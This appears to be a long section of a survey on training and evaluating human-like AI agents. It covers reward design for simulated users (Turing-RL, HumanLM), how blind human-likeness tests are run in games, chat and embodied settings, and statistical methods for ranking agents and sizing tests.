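Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. If a judge gives three replies 3 out of 7 and the fourth 4, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The advantages would be the same if the fourth reply had scored 7. One point of noise in the judge's scores can therefore cause as large an update as an obvious difference between replies.

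*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for long training runs, in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest responses and 10% of the older data. The current policy then becomes the new reference. Updating the reward model serves the same purpose as the fresh comparisons in the backflip experiment.

### Turing-RL

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a real user's next message. Their method, Turing-RL, uses GRPO with a reward for messages that are hard to distinguish from that particular user's. They tested it on chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions.

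Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate real users' replies. The model's input is some of the user's earlier conversations, a short description of the user that another language model wrote from them, and the current conversation. Before this training, Qwen3-8B wrote an explanation of what might have led the user to write each reply. Training on these explanations as well as the replies taught it to reason before answering. The trained model was the starting policy for GRPO, which used different users.

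During GRPO, the policy writes four replies to each conversation. A much larger language model, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each one with what the user really wrote, without being told which is which. It considers what part of the conversation each reply responds to, whether the user would plausibly have that goal, and whether the style and length fit the user's earlier messages. It then gives a score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real reply looks far more likely to be the user's, 4 means that the judge cannot tell, and 7 means that the generated reply looks far more likely. The reward is

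r = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 is a safeguard against replies that exploit the judge. Suppose the four replies score 2, 4, 5 and 7. Their average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.204, which gives these advantages:

| Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | −1.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Without the cap, the last two advantages would be 0.28 and 1.39, so the policy would learn mostly from the reply that scored 7. Even with the cap, a reply that the judge cannot distinguish from the human's gets a lower reward than one that the judge finds slightly more human.

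Wang and colleagues added a penalty for replies whose length differed too much from that of the real reply. The penalty did not apply to chat replies between 60% and 140% of the real length, or to Reddit replies between 80% and 110%. The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so keeping the replies sensible depended heavily on the cap and the length penalty.

For the blind test, they recruited 360 people online. Each participant read the earlier messages of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies that user had written. One reply was real and the other came from a model. Wang and colleagues discarded participants who failed too many questions about what they had read, and kept 600 judgements for each model on each site. These are the shares of judgements in which participants chose the model's reply, with 95% confidence intervals:

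| Model | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | .49 ± .061 | .41 ± .045 |
| Rewarded for similarity to the real reply | .50 ± .055 | .52 ± .049 |
| Turing-RL | .57 ± .050 | .50 ± .051 |

Turing-RL improved on imitation in both settings, and both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.044 for chat and 0.0095 for Reddit). On Reddit, participants could often recognize the imitating model, but they no longer could after reinforcement learning. Training with the similarity reward also achieved this, with no significant difference from Turing-RL (p = 0.61).

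In chat, participants already could not distinguish the imitating model from real users. Turing-RL then raised the win rate above 50%, so participants chose its replies more often than the real ones. Perceived human-likeness increased, but a perfect copy of the users would have stayed at 50%. The extra reward for scores above 4 may explain this, although the experiment doesn't test that.

Wang and colleagues advise treating the human results as confirmation of broad trends, especially on Reddit, where participants had more to read and took longer to decide. They also ask whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model they used for automatic evaluation, might be a better judge, since it was usually at least as accurate as people at identifying the real reply. Like HAL's score, that accuracy is useful for detecting machines, but it does not make the model a better measure of how human a reply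 seems to people.

### Similarity, probability or indistinguishability

Researchers who train language models to simulate people disagree about what to reward. Wang and colleagues argue that one person could say many different things in the same situation, so a model should not have to reproduce the recorded reply. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) reward similarity to the real reply's meaning rather than its wording. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* argues for maximizing the log-probability of the real reply.

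These rewards can favour different policies. Suppose 60% of people would give reply A and 40% reply B, and a judge finds both equally human. One policy gives each reply as often as people do, and the other gives reply A 99% of the time. For simplicity, the similarity reward is 1 if the policy's reply matches the person's and 0 otherwise.

| Average reward | Policy that matches people | Policy that nearly always gives A |
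|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability, as in Turing-RL | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to the real reply | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability of the real reply | −0.67 | −1.85 |

In this example, similarity favours the repetitive policy, and indistinguishability favours neither. Only log-probability favours the policy that matches people, because it heavily penalizes a model for assigning near-zero probability to something people often say. A KL penalty can preserve some variety under the other two rewards, but only if the starting policy has that variety.

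A weakness of log-probability is that it also depends on the exact words. Wu and colleagues point out that "not a good start" and "bad idea" can express the same disagreement. A model trained to predict words may learn that a user likes emojis and still get the user's opinion wrong. In their tests, models trained by imitation captured people's tone well but wrote overly long replies and frequently took the opposite side.

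HumanLM has the model describe the user's likely state of mind under six headings: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. A language-model judge scores how well each description fits the user's real reply and how well the model's complete reply matches it. GRPO trains the model on both kinds of score. Scoring only the complete reply gives less precise feedback, because a reply with the right stance but the wrong emotion can score the same as one with the right emotion but the wrong stance.

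Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to answer a Reddit post and then rate three models' attempts to predict their answer. Participants rated HumanLM's attempt the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for a model trained only on the similarity of complete replies. They compared the models with one another, so 41.4% is not a win rate against people.

The improvement in human-likeness was smaller. About 85 participants called HumanLM's reply "quite natural" or indistinguishable from a human's, and about 80 said the same of the untrained model's. The participants knew which answer was their own, so this did not test whether either model could pass for a person.

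*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports much worse results from rewarding similarity to the real reply. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on everyday conversations, using a judge model of the same size to score whether a reply had the same meaning and information as the real one. In blind comparisons with real replies, the models trained with this judge never won. The untrained model won 36.5% of comparisons, a model trained by ordinary imitation won 47.25%, and a model trained on log-probability with reasoning won 49.75%.

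In that last model, the reasoning z comes before the reply, and the objective is to maximize

E[ln p(y|x, z)]

where y is the real reply, x is the conversation, and the average runs over different pieces of reasoning. This is a lower bound on the log-probability of the real reply. Suppose one line of reasoning gives the real reply a probability of 2% and another gives it 8%. The objective averages their logarithms, which gives −3.22, while the logarithm of the average probability, 5%, is −3.00. Training makes the second line of reasoning more likely. It also makes the real reply more likely after either one.

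This training collapsed unless the researchers removed the KL penalty by setting β to zero. The penalty may be less necessary with the log-probability reward than with a judge's score, because that reward is tied to replies people wrote.

The human evidence for the method is limited. Two annotators judged 100 conversations for each model, so a 2.5-point difference between reasoning and ordinary imitation could easily be chance. They also chose the more natural and appropriate reply, which is close to choosing the more human-like one but not the same. The total failure of the judge-trained models is much clearer. It shows that a weak similarity judge can ruin a model, but not that every judge will.

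The similarity reward did far better in the study by Wang and colleagues, reaching about 50% against real replies. They started from a model that had already learned to imitate people, while the failed models started from an ordinary assistant. Their judge was also far larger and considered the user's earlier messages when scoring. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Wang and colleagues also did not test either rival method in full. Their similarity reward scored complete replies without HumanLM's separate descriptions of the user's state of mind. Their log-probability version rewarded useful reasoning but left out the part of the objective that directly makes the real reply more likely, because training was more stable without it. That version did worse under the automatic judge, so they did not include it in the human test. Their results are evidence that the Turing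 reward works better than these simplified versions, but they do not show which full method works best.

Indistinguishability is the most direct of the three rewards for simulated patients, which mainly need to seem human. Log-probability is the only one that penalizes a model for getting the frequencies of people's answers wrong, which matters for simulated survey respondents.

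## How a blind test of human-likeness is run

In a blind test, hiding the agents' names is easy, but judges can also guess the source of a clip from how the video was cut, a difference in the task or the order of the clips. If they do, the result reflects those clues as well as the behaviour.

### What "blind" requires

A sound test has five safeguards:

- Judges do not know which behaviours came from people. In a live test, nobody who speaks to them during the session should know either.
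- A program shuffles the pairs for each judge and decides at random which behaviour appears on the left. If the human were always on the left, a judge who noticed this could get every remaining pair right.
- People and agents do the same task under the same conditions, with the same information and controls as far as possible.
- The researchers remove identifying marks from the recordings.
- The judges did not supply the training labels. A reward model can pick up the tastes of one group of labellers, and the agent may then convince that group more easily than it convinces strangers.

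A reasonable rule for blinding the judges is to remove identifying marks that come from the recording process and keep those that the agent's eventual audience would notice. This would remove a computer's name on the screen, which has nothing to do with how a character moves. It would keep the fixed turning angles of the navigation agents built by Devlin and colleagues, which might give the agents away but would also be visible to anyone who played against them. Similarly, if a chatbot will answer users instantly, adding a delay during the test hides a difference that users will experience.

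### What each kind of trial can show

In a *human-against-agent trial*, the judge compares one behaviour from a person with one from an agent and says which is the person's. In a *ranking trial*, the judge says which of two behaviours is more human-like, and both may come from agents. Most researchers run these trials on recordings, but in an interactive test the judge talks to the agent or plays with it.

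| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-against-agent trial | How close an agent comes to passing for a person | Hardly separates agents that judges nearly always catch |
| Ranking trial | Which agent seems more human-like | The winner may still be easy to recognise as a machine |
| Interactive test | Whether an agent stays convincing when somebody responds to it | Every session is different and takes up a person's time |

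The human-against-agent trial is easy to interpret because judges who cannot tell an agent from a person choose the agent as the human 50% of the time. But the trial is of little use early in development. If judges correctly identify both the old and the new version of an agent in 95% of pairs, the trial cannot show that the new one moves more like a person, but a ranking trial between the two versions could.

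Researchers can connect the two scales by including human recordings in the ranking trial without telling the judges. Luqman and colleagues did this in their test of simulated robot hands. The test had seven entrants, six agents and the human demonstrators, which form 21 possible pairs. Each judge compared 21 pairs of videos.

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 also used human judges to rank agents. Entrants built agents for Minecraft tasks with no obvious reward function, such as finding a cave or building a house that suits its village. Judges watched two agents attempt the same task and chose between them, and the organisers used these choices to rank the agents. The judges mainly assessed how well an agent did the task, so an agent that built a good house in a mechanical way could still rank highly. The same procedure can rank agents by human-likeness if the judges choose the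 agent that seems more human instead.

### The Navigation Turing Test survey, step by step

Devlin and colleagues describe each decision behind their human survey, which makes it a good model. The survey compared human players with the symbolic and hybrid navigation agents.

1. People and agents started in the same area and ran to one of 16 possible targets. The researchers disabled attacks and special abilities, so neither side could do anything except navigate.
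2. The researchers covered the computer's name tag and cut every video to begin when the character landed on the main map.
3. They cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos. People had to end each recording by hand, so their characters briefly stood still at the end.
4. They drew videos at random from the available recordings and paired videos with the same target.
5. They ran two studies with 30 judges each. Every judge in a study saw the same ten pairs, in a different random order. Six pairs contained a human and an agent, and four contained the two agents.
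6. For each pair, judges answered "Which video is more likely to be human?", explained their choice and rated their certainty on a five-point scale.

Without the cut in step 3, judges could have learned to pick whichever character stopped moving at the end of the video, regardless of how human its behavior looked. The researchers trimmed only the human videos because only those had this fault. Applying the same cut to every video would have left part of the clue in place, even though it would have looked fairer.

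Judges answered the same question about all ten pairs, so they could not tell from the wording that four pairs included no human. This kept them from judging those pairs by a different standard. But the question has no correct answer for those four pairs, and a judge who suspected this might have answered carelessly.

In the first study, judges compared the human with the hybrid agent and identified the human in 84% of pairs on average. In the second study, which used the symbolic agent instead, the average was 77% and judges were less certain of their choices.

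The 180 judgements in each study all concern the same six pairs, so the figures are less precise than that number might suggest. If an obvious giveaway in one pair had raised accuracy on it from 50% to 100%, the study's average would have risen by about eight percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two studies. Showing different judges different recordings would have reduced the effect of any one pair. The human recordings reserved for testing came from only three players, and the judges all worked for the organisation that ran the survey, so the results might not hold for other players or for the general public.

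### How the other clips in a test affect a judgement

Across the four agent-only pairs in each study, judges chose the hybrid agent over the symbolic one 78% of the time in the first study but only 62% in the second. Devlin and colleagues found that chance alone was unlikely to produce such a large difference (p = 0.013). They doubted that the videos explained it, because they had matched the characteristics of the agents' videos across the two studies.

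They suggest that the rest of the survey influenced the judges, perhaps through anchoring, in which earlier examples set the standard for later ones, or through repeated exposure. The hybrid agent appeared in all ten pairs of the first study and four pairs of the second, while the symbolic agent appeared in four pairs of the first and all ten of the second. Each agent did better against the other in the study where judges saw it more often. This fits the exposure explanation, but the two studies also used different judges, whose choices varied widely.

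The two kinds of trial also rank the agents differently. When judges compared each agent with a person, they correctly identified the hybrid agent 84% of the time and the symbolic agent 77% of the time, which suggests that the symbolic agent was closer to human. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these accuracies imply that the hybrid agent should win only 39% of direct comparisons with the symbolic agent, but it won most of them in both studies. The small number of pairs or the change of judges could explain the discrepancy. The judges' criteria could also explain it, since a flaw that stands out beside a real person may matter less when both characters are machines.

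An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning judges at random to surveys that share the same agent-only pairs but otherwise show different clips. Until then, researchers comparing two agents should test them in the same survey, show them equally often, and publish the full set of pairs. Win rates from different surveys are not directly comparable if the judges saw different mixes of behaviours.

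### How choosing the best clips can undermine a test

Random selection (step 4) matters because judges can assess only the clips they see. Luqman and colleagues chose clips differently when they compared MAQ with its hierarchical version, HiMAQ. For each agent and task, they recorded 25 attempts, ranked them by a score that combined task success with human-likeness, and drew each test clip at random from the top five.

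They applied this rule to every agent, so they did not deliberately favour their own, but the rule can still help some agents more than others. Suppose that five of agent A's 25 attempts look better than anything agent B does, and the other 20 look worse. Judges who always recognise the better movement would choose B in 80% of comparisons if the clips were picked at random, but would choose A every time if the clips came from each agent's best five attempts. The second result describes only A's best attempts, and a person working beside A would usually see one of the other 20.

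The effect could be large on the task of picking up and moving a ball. The best HiMAQ agent succeeded in 23% of its attempts, or about six in 25. Its top five clips could therefore all show successes, while more than three-quarters of randomly chosen clips would show failures. Evaluators said they immediately recognized some agents as non-human because they failed to complete the task, so hiding failures probably makes an agent seem more human.

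Selecting clips by human-likeness can also undermine the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether people see the improvement that the automatic similarity measures show. If the ranking score used those measures, the researchers had already removed many of the clips on which the measures and the judges might have disagreed. A test of an automatic measure should include clips that it scores low.

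The rule also favours agents over people if it applies only to agents. One judge mistook a person's repeated overshooting for a machine's, so at least one flawed human recording reached the judges. The rule could have kept a comparable flaw in an agent from them, even if the flaw appeared in most of the agent's attempts.

Researchers can still exclude recordings for good reasons, such as a simulator crash or a clip too short to judge. They should set the exclusion rules before looking at the results and apply them equally to recordings of people and agents. If they also want to show an agent's best performance, they can report it separately, alongside the result for randomly chosen clips.

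### Choosing the human recordings

Human recordings can also distort a comparison. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GEMS, a system that simulates everyday life in a 3D home. Many such systems choose only actions that serve a goal. GEMS adds habits, so a character cleaning the kitchen may stop to adjust their glasses or stretch their shoulders.

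The researchers recruited 94 people online for two blind studies. In one, 53 people compared written sequences of actions, and in the other, 41 compared videos of animated characters. Each study had six sources of behaviour: GEMS, a version of GEMS without habits, three rival systems and real people. Every participant judged one example of each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, choosing the behaviour that seemed more human-like.

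| Comparison | Written actions | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| GEMS chosen over real people | 43.4% (23 of 53) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| GEMS chosen over the version without habits | 66.0% (35 of 53) | 68.3% (28 of 41) |

Because each figure rests on one judgement per participant, a few votes could change the result in the first row, which looks close to the 50% expected if judges could not tell GEMS from people. Four more votes for GEMS in the first study, or two in the second, would have put it ahead of the real people. A similar change in the other direction would have made it look clearly artificial.

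The human examples came from two existing datasets, EgoLife and TRUMANS, while the researchers set the goals and starting conditions for the simulated characters. The people and the characters were therefore not doing the same tasks in the same circumstances. If a recorded person happened to do something dull or hard to follow, GEMS could win that comparison because of the activity. In the written study, a person or program also has to describe what the real people did, so a judge may respond to the description's wording or level of detail.

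The second row is stronger evidence because GEMS and the version without habits differ only in the habits. Both results were statistically significant. Adding habits apparently makes simulated daily life seem more human. To measure how far GEMS still is from a real person, researchers could ask people to carry out the same goals in a matching room, then describe or animate their behaviour in the same way as the system's.

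### Judging an opponent during a game

In Alan Turing's original 1950 proposal, the judge could question both respondents. Devlin and colleagues suggest that such questioning may be the key to detecting finer differences between agents. Live questioning also removes the problem of clip selection, because researchers cannot replace a poor performance with a better one after the session.

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) adapted the idea to video games and reported the first results from a contest built on it, the 2K BotPrize. The contest used *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a fast shooting game. In the first contest, in 2008, each match brought together a judge, a human player and a bot (a character controlled by a program). The organisers gave the characters random names, turned off chat, and limited the bots to information that a human player could reasonably have. No bot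 seemed more human than any of the human players.

By 2012 the players were the judges. Each carried a "judging gun" along with the usual weapons and used it to tag opponents as human or bot. A character's humanness rating was the percentage of its tags that marked it as human. According to New Atlas, a bot needed at least 50% to win the prize, and the best result before 2012 was 37.5%, in 2011.

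Two bots passed the threshold in 2012. MirrorBot scored 52.2%, and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%. Popular Science's *Artificially Intelligent Gamer Bots Convince Judges They’re More Human Than Humans* (2012) put the average for the human players at 40%.

Gizmodo objected that the human players should have scored 100%, so the judges must have failed to recognise human behaviour. This is partly right, since judges who could identify people perfectly would have rated every person at 100% and every bot at 0%. But judges who cannot tell the two apart would give both the same rating, which need not be 50% because it depends on how readily they call anyone human. The bots should therefore be compared with the human players rather than with a fixed threshold such as 50%, which the average human player did not reach.

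The bots' lead of about 12 points shows that judges used cues that favoured the bots. *MirrorBot* argues that mirroring, or imitating other players' behaviour, helped the bot seem human. A player who sees an opponent copy their movements may well think that somebody is responding to them. Human players had less reason to mirror others because they were trying to win the game, while the bots' developers were trying to win a prize for seeming human.

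Mirroring the judge's movements would be much less effective in a recorded test, because a viewer who had not made the original movement would see only a character moving oddly. Interactive tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in recordings, but they can also give an agent new ways to influence its judge.

### Judging a partner in conversation

In the chat experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges talked to a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes before deciding which was the human. This format avoids the ambiguity of the BotPrize ratings because a judge can't pick the machine without rejecting the real person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and the real person in the other 27%.

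The experiment also included systems that were expected to fail. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, and GPT-4o won 21%. These results show that judges were not simply guessing, which would have given every system about 50%. Without such a control, a high win rate could come from inattentive judges rather than a convincing agent.

Judges identified Llama 3.1 as the human in 56% of its games, which was not significantly different from an even split. It is a better example of a system that judges could not distinguish from a person than GPT-4.5, which they picked as the human more often than they picked the real people. Both models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, so the results apply to the models with those instructions. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and ran the test on two independent groups of participants, which makes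 a lucky sample or an analysis chosen to suit the results a less likely explanation. The five-minute limit still matters because a longer conversation would give judges more chances to notice repetition or a contradiction.

### A team game without human opponents

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) studied a shooting game in which two teams of two compete to hold a zone. Fifteen people played in human teams against three kinds of AI team, in varying order. One AI team followed hand-written rules. A second used a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the third, a language model chose among four trained skills for each character about twice a second.

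At the end, participants picked the team that felt most like competent human players:

| AI team | Participants who picked it | Games won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with trained skills | 9 of 15 | 25.6% |
| Single trained policy | 5 of 15 | 1.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 1 of 15 | 13.3% |

The question mentioned competence, so participants might have favoured the strongest team. But winning cannot fully explain their choices, because the single policy received five votes after winning only one of its 90 games. The votes suggest a preference for the language model but do not firmly establish one. Hösch and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 for the difference from an even split, while a standard chi-square test on the three counts gives about 0.04.

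This was effectively a ranking trial, and it cannot show how close any team came to passing for human. Participants also rated human-likeness on a five-point scale, and even the best team averaged 2.8, just below the neutral point. Hösch and colleagues suggest that people who know they are playing against AI may expect less than human-level behaviour. Because the trial included no human opponents, we can't tell whether a human team would have scored higher.

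One participant said that opponents who always behaved in the same way felt like bots, while those that adapted felt more human. Participants can notice this difference through repeated play, but a judge who watches one short clip of each team could not. Participants also disagreed about the language-model team's jumping, which some took as a sign of a human player and another thought was too erratic to be human.

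Several participants noticed that the AI teams ran to the zone at once, while the people first had to find it. The AI teams could do this because the trained policies received the zone's direction and distance as input. The BotPrize had a rule against such advantages. Developers could hide the zone's position from the agents until it came into view, or show human players a marker from the start. A human team playing under the same conditions would then provide the baseline that the test lacked.

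## From individual judgements to a ranking

A blind test produces a list of choices, each between two behaviours. Researchers can rank the agents from these choices in several ways, which sometimes put different agents first. They also have to work out how much of the result could be due to chance.

### Win rates and Bradley-Terry scores

Suppose judges compare three invented agents:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
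|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 | A wins 12, B wins 8 |
| B against C | 40 | B wins 32, C wins 8 |
| A against C | 10 | A wins 7, C wins 3 |

The simplest measure is the win rate. A won 19 of its 30 comparisons (63%), B won 40 of 60 (67%) and C won 11 of 50 (22%). B comes first, even though judges usually preferred A when they saw the two together. This is because two-thirds of B's comparisons were against C, the weakest agent, compared with one-third of A's.

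A Bradley-Terry fit takes the opponents into account. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. B beat C at odds of 4 to 1, which suggests a score of ln 4 = 1.39 for B. A beat B at odds of 1.5 to 1, which puts A another 0.41 higher, at 1.79. With these scores, A should win 12 comparisons against B and 8.6 against C, or 20.6 in total. It won 19, so 1.79 is too high.

The best-fitting scores make every agent's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A computer finds them by repeated small adjustments, which here lead to 1.42 for A, 1.23 for B and 0 for C. A's predicted wins are then 20 × 0.547 + 10 × 0.805 = 19.0, which matches its actual number. A ranks first, but its predicted chance of beating B is only 55%. This is lower than the 60% in their direct comparisons because the scores also reflect A's weaker-than-expected result against C.

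The method needs a chain of comparisons that connects all the agents. If the agents fall into two groups that judges never compare with each other, the method can't determine how far apart the groups' scores are. The score of an agent that wins every comparison grows without limit, so researchers usually add a small penalty for extreme scores.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo ratings come from chess and change after every comparison. The expected result for agent A is

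E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. A's rating then changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with one unit of score equal to about 174 Elo points.

Hasan and colleagues started each chatbot at an Elo rating of 1500 and set K to 32. If A beats B in the first comparison, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. Suppose B then beats C, and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so a Bradley-Terry fit would score them equally, but their Elo ratings end at 1498.5 for A, 1500.7 for B and 1500.8 for C. To reduce the effect of order, Hasan and colleagues shuffled their comparisons 500 times and averaged the ratings.

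The average was 1557 for Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training and 1519.5 before it. The gap of 37.5 points implies that the trained version would score

1 / (1 + 10^(−37.5/400)) = 0.554

against the untrained one, or about 55%. The ratings also reproduce the overall win rates of all three chatbots to within half a percentage point, so this estimate fits the rest of the data.

A "likely" answer gave the favoured chatbot 0.75 of a win and the other 0.25, so a score of 55% can differ from the share of judges who preferred the trained version. The two would be equal if every judge had answered "certainly", but if every judge had answered "likely", about 60% would have had to prefer the trained version to produce the same score.

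TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, stores an estimate of each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. New agents usually start with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. If one new agent beats another and ties are impossible, the winner's estimate rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.19. Later results have less effect as the uncertainty shrinks, whereas in Elo with a fixed K, the hundredth comparison can move a rating as much as the first.

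Elo and TrueSkill suit a leaderboard that new agents keep joining. A Bradley-Terry fit is usually better for a finished test of agents that no longer change, because it uses all the comparisons at once and ignores their order.

### Why a win rate depends on the opponents

MAQ+RLPD had a win rate of 71% in the ranking trial run by Guo and colleagues, but the same kind of agent had a win rate of only 48% in the later trial by Luqman and colleagues. When judges compared the agent directly with human recordings, they chose it 39% of the time in the first study and 37% in the second, so the drop in win rate does not mean that the agent had become much less human-like.

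The two ranking trials used very different opponents. The first included four agents trained without MAQ, and judges usually recognised those four as machines. In the second, all the other agents used either MAQ or its successor, HiMAQ.

The Bradley-Terry model can estimate how much this matters. The human-against-agent trials show how far each agent scores below the human recordings, and the differences between the agents' scores predict how often MAQ+RLPD would beat each opponent. The table gives the average of these predictions, assuming that MAQ+RLPD meets every opponent equally often.

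| MAQ+RLPD | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen over a human recording | 39% | 37% |
| Predicted win rate in ranking trial | 63% | 49% |
| Actual win rate in ranking trial | 71% | 48% |

By this estimate, the change of opponents and the slightly lower result against people account for 14 of the 23 points. The other 9 could come from chance, different judges or how the researchers chose the clips.

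Entrants can face different opponents even within one study. Guo and colleagues had eight entrants, which form 28 pairs, but showed each judge at most 17 pairs to avoid tiring them. They divided each entrant's wins by its appearances, which doesn't correct for which opponents it faced.

To compare results across studies, researchers should reuse some of the same clips, including human recordings, and publish the result for every pair. Others can then fit one set of scores to both studies. This works only if the judges answered the same question and had similar standards.

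### What 17 votes out of 20 can show

In the humanoid-jump experiment, 17 of 20 volunteers preferred the jump that a person had guided. An exact binomial test asks how often guessing would produce a result at least this lopsided. Twenty guesses can fall in 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and 1,351 of them give the guided jump 17 or more votes. Doubling this to include equally strong results for the other jump gives

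p = 2 × 1,351 / 1,048,576 = 0.0026

so guessing is an unlikely explanation. The exact 95% interval for the share of people who would prefer the guided jump runs from 62% to 97%. At 62%, 17 or more votes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 97%, so would 17 or fewer. The volunteers clearly had a preference, but twenty votes leave its strength very uncertain.

A thousand more votes on the same two videos would narrow the interval but give no information about other training runs. If the two methods were equally good but individual runs varied in quality by chance, a vote between one run of each would often produce a clear winner.

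To compare the methods, researchers would have to train several agents with each, pair them across methods and count each pair once. If judges favoured the guided agent in all five of five pairs, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.063. If they favoured it in all six of six, the p-value would be 0.031. A significant result at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least six pairs of training runs, even if judges favour the same method in every pair.

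### How many judgements a test needs

The number of judgements needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, a test needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent judgements. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its *power*).

| True win rate | Independent judgements needed |
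|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Most tests so far have been too small to detect small differences. Judges compared the HAL-trained chatbot with its untrained version only 108 times. If each answer had been a simple win or loss, a test of that size would have detected a true win rate of 55% less than a fifth of the time. In the ranking trial by Luqman and colleagues, the 22 judges gave only about 22 votes for each pair of entrants. One entrant would have to win 17 of the 22 to be significantly ahead of the other. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that more evaluators and formal significance tests would strengthen their findings.

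These numbers also assume that every judgement is independent. A judge who thinks that short messages are a sign of a human will favour the briefer chatbot in trial after trial, so five answers from that judge provide less information than one answer from each of five people. If each judge gives m answers, the effective number of judgements is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same judge. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if the judge's first answer determines all the others. With ρ = 0.1, 500 answers from 100 judges are worth 357 independent ones, but 500 answers from ten judges are worth only 85. The test that needed 780 independent judgements would need about 1,090 from judges who answer five questions each.

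The same formula applies when many judges see the same clips. Milani and colleagues recruited 92 judges, who each judged the reward-shaping agent on the same six pairs of videos, for a total of 552 judgements. If judgements of the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the 552 would provide as much information as about 55 independent judgements, and ten times as many judges would raise that only to about 59.

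The effect is visible in the test of Turing-RL, in which six people judged each of 100 replies. In chat, 600 independent judgements would give a margin of error of about 4.0 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report a margin of 5.0 points, which corresponds to about 375 independent judgements. To compare two models, they used a permutation test that kept the judgements about each simulated user together. This test repeatedly swaps the two models' results for randomly chosen users and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. In chat, Turing-RL beat the similarity-trained model by this test (p = 0.022).

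### What it should mean to pass

Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the 95% interval included 50%. This rule is clearer than an informal claim that people could not tell the difference, but it makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. If 12 of 20 judges identify the human, the interval runs from 36% to 81%. The agent passes, even though the result is compatible with judges identifying the human four times out of five.

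The reported interval for the reward-shaping agent was 50% to 50%. This overstates the precision, because each judge gave only six answers, and a median of three correct is expected for any accuracy between about 43% and 57%. When Milani and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 judges from the 92, the interval averaged 44% to 63%.

A failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof by requiring researchers to show that any difference is small:

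1. Before collecting data, they choose the largest departure from 50% that would not matter for their purpose, such as five percentage points.
2. They test whether the true rate is above 45% and, separately, whether it is below 55%, each at the 5% level.
3. They claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between 45% and 55%.

If the true rate is exactly 50%, about 860 independent judgements give an 80% chance of success. A margin of ten points reduces the number needed to about 215. A larger margin might be acceptable for a background character in a game but too generous for an agent that will talk to the same person every day.

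Wang and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, but the intervals they report show how one would work with a five-point margin:

| Model | Chosen over the real reply | Approximate 90% interval | Within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, chat | 49% | 44–54% | No |
| Similarity reward, chat | 50% | 45–55% | Yes, barely |
| Turing-RL, chat | 57% | 53–61% | No |
| Imitation only, Reddit | 41% | 37–45% | No |
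| Similarity reward, Reddit | 52% | 48–56% | No |
| Turing-RL, Reddit | 50% | 46–54% | Yes |

The imitation model in chat came within one point of an even split, but its interval is too wide to support equivalence. The evidence for equivalence is strongest for Turing-RL on Reddit, especially as participants there could often recognise the imitation model, so they were not simply guessing.

### When an agent seems more human than people

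Turing-RL's win rate of 57% in chat is significantly above 50%. An agent can match the judges' idea of a person more closely than real people do, even though it cannot be more human than they are.

When agents compete against people, a higher win rate means a closer match only up to 50%. A rate of 57% is as far from indistinguishable as 43%, because someone who knew about the judges' bias could pick whichever reply seemed less human and find the real user 57% of the time. Using the same rule, they would have been right in the 73% of games that GPT-4.5 won against a real person.

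The chat judges may have taken a relevant, characteristic reply as a sign of the real user, even though real users often write something less fitting. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other results suggest it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's earlier behaviour, and in chat Turing-RL scored higher than the real users. In one example, the real user changed the subject, while all the models stayed with the previous topic.

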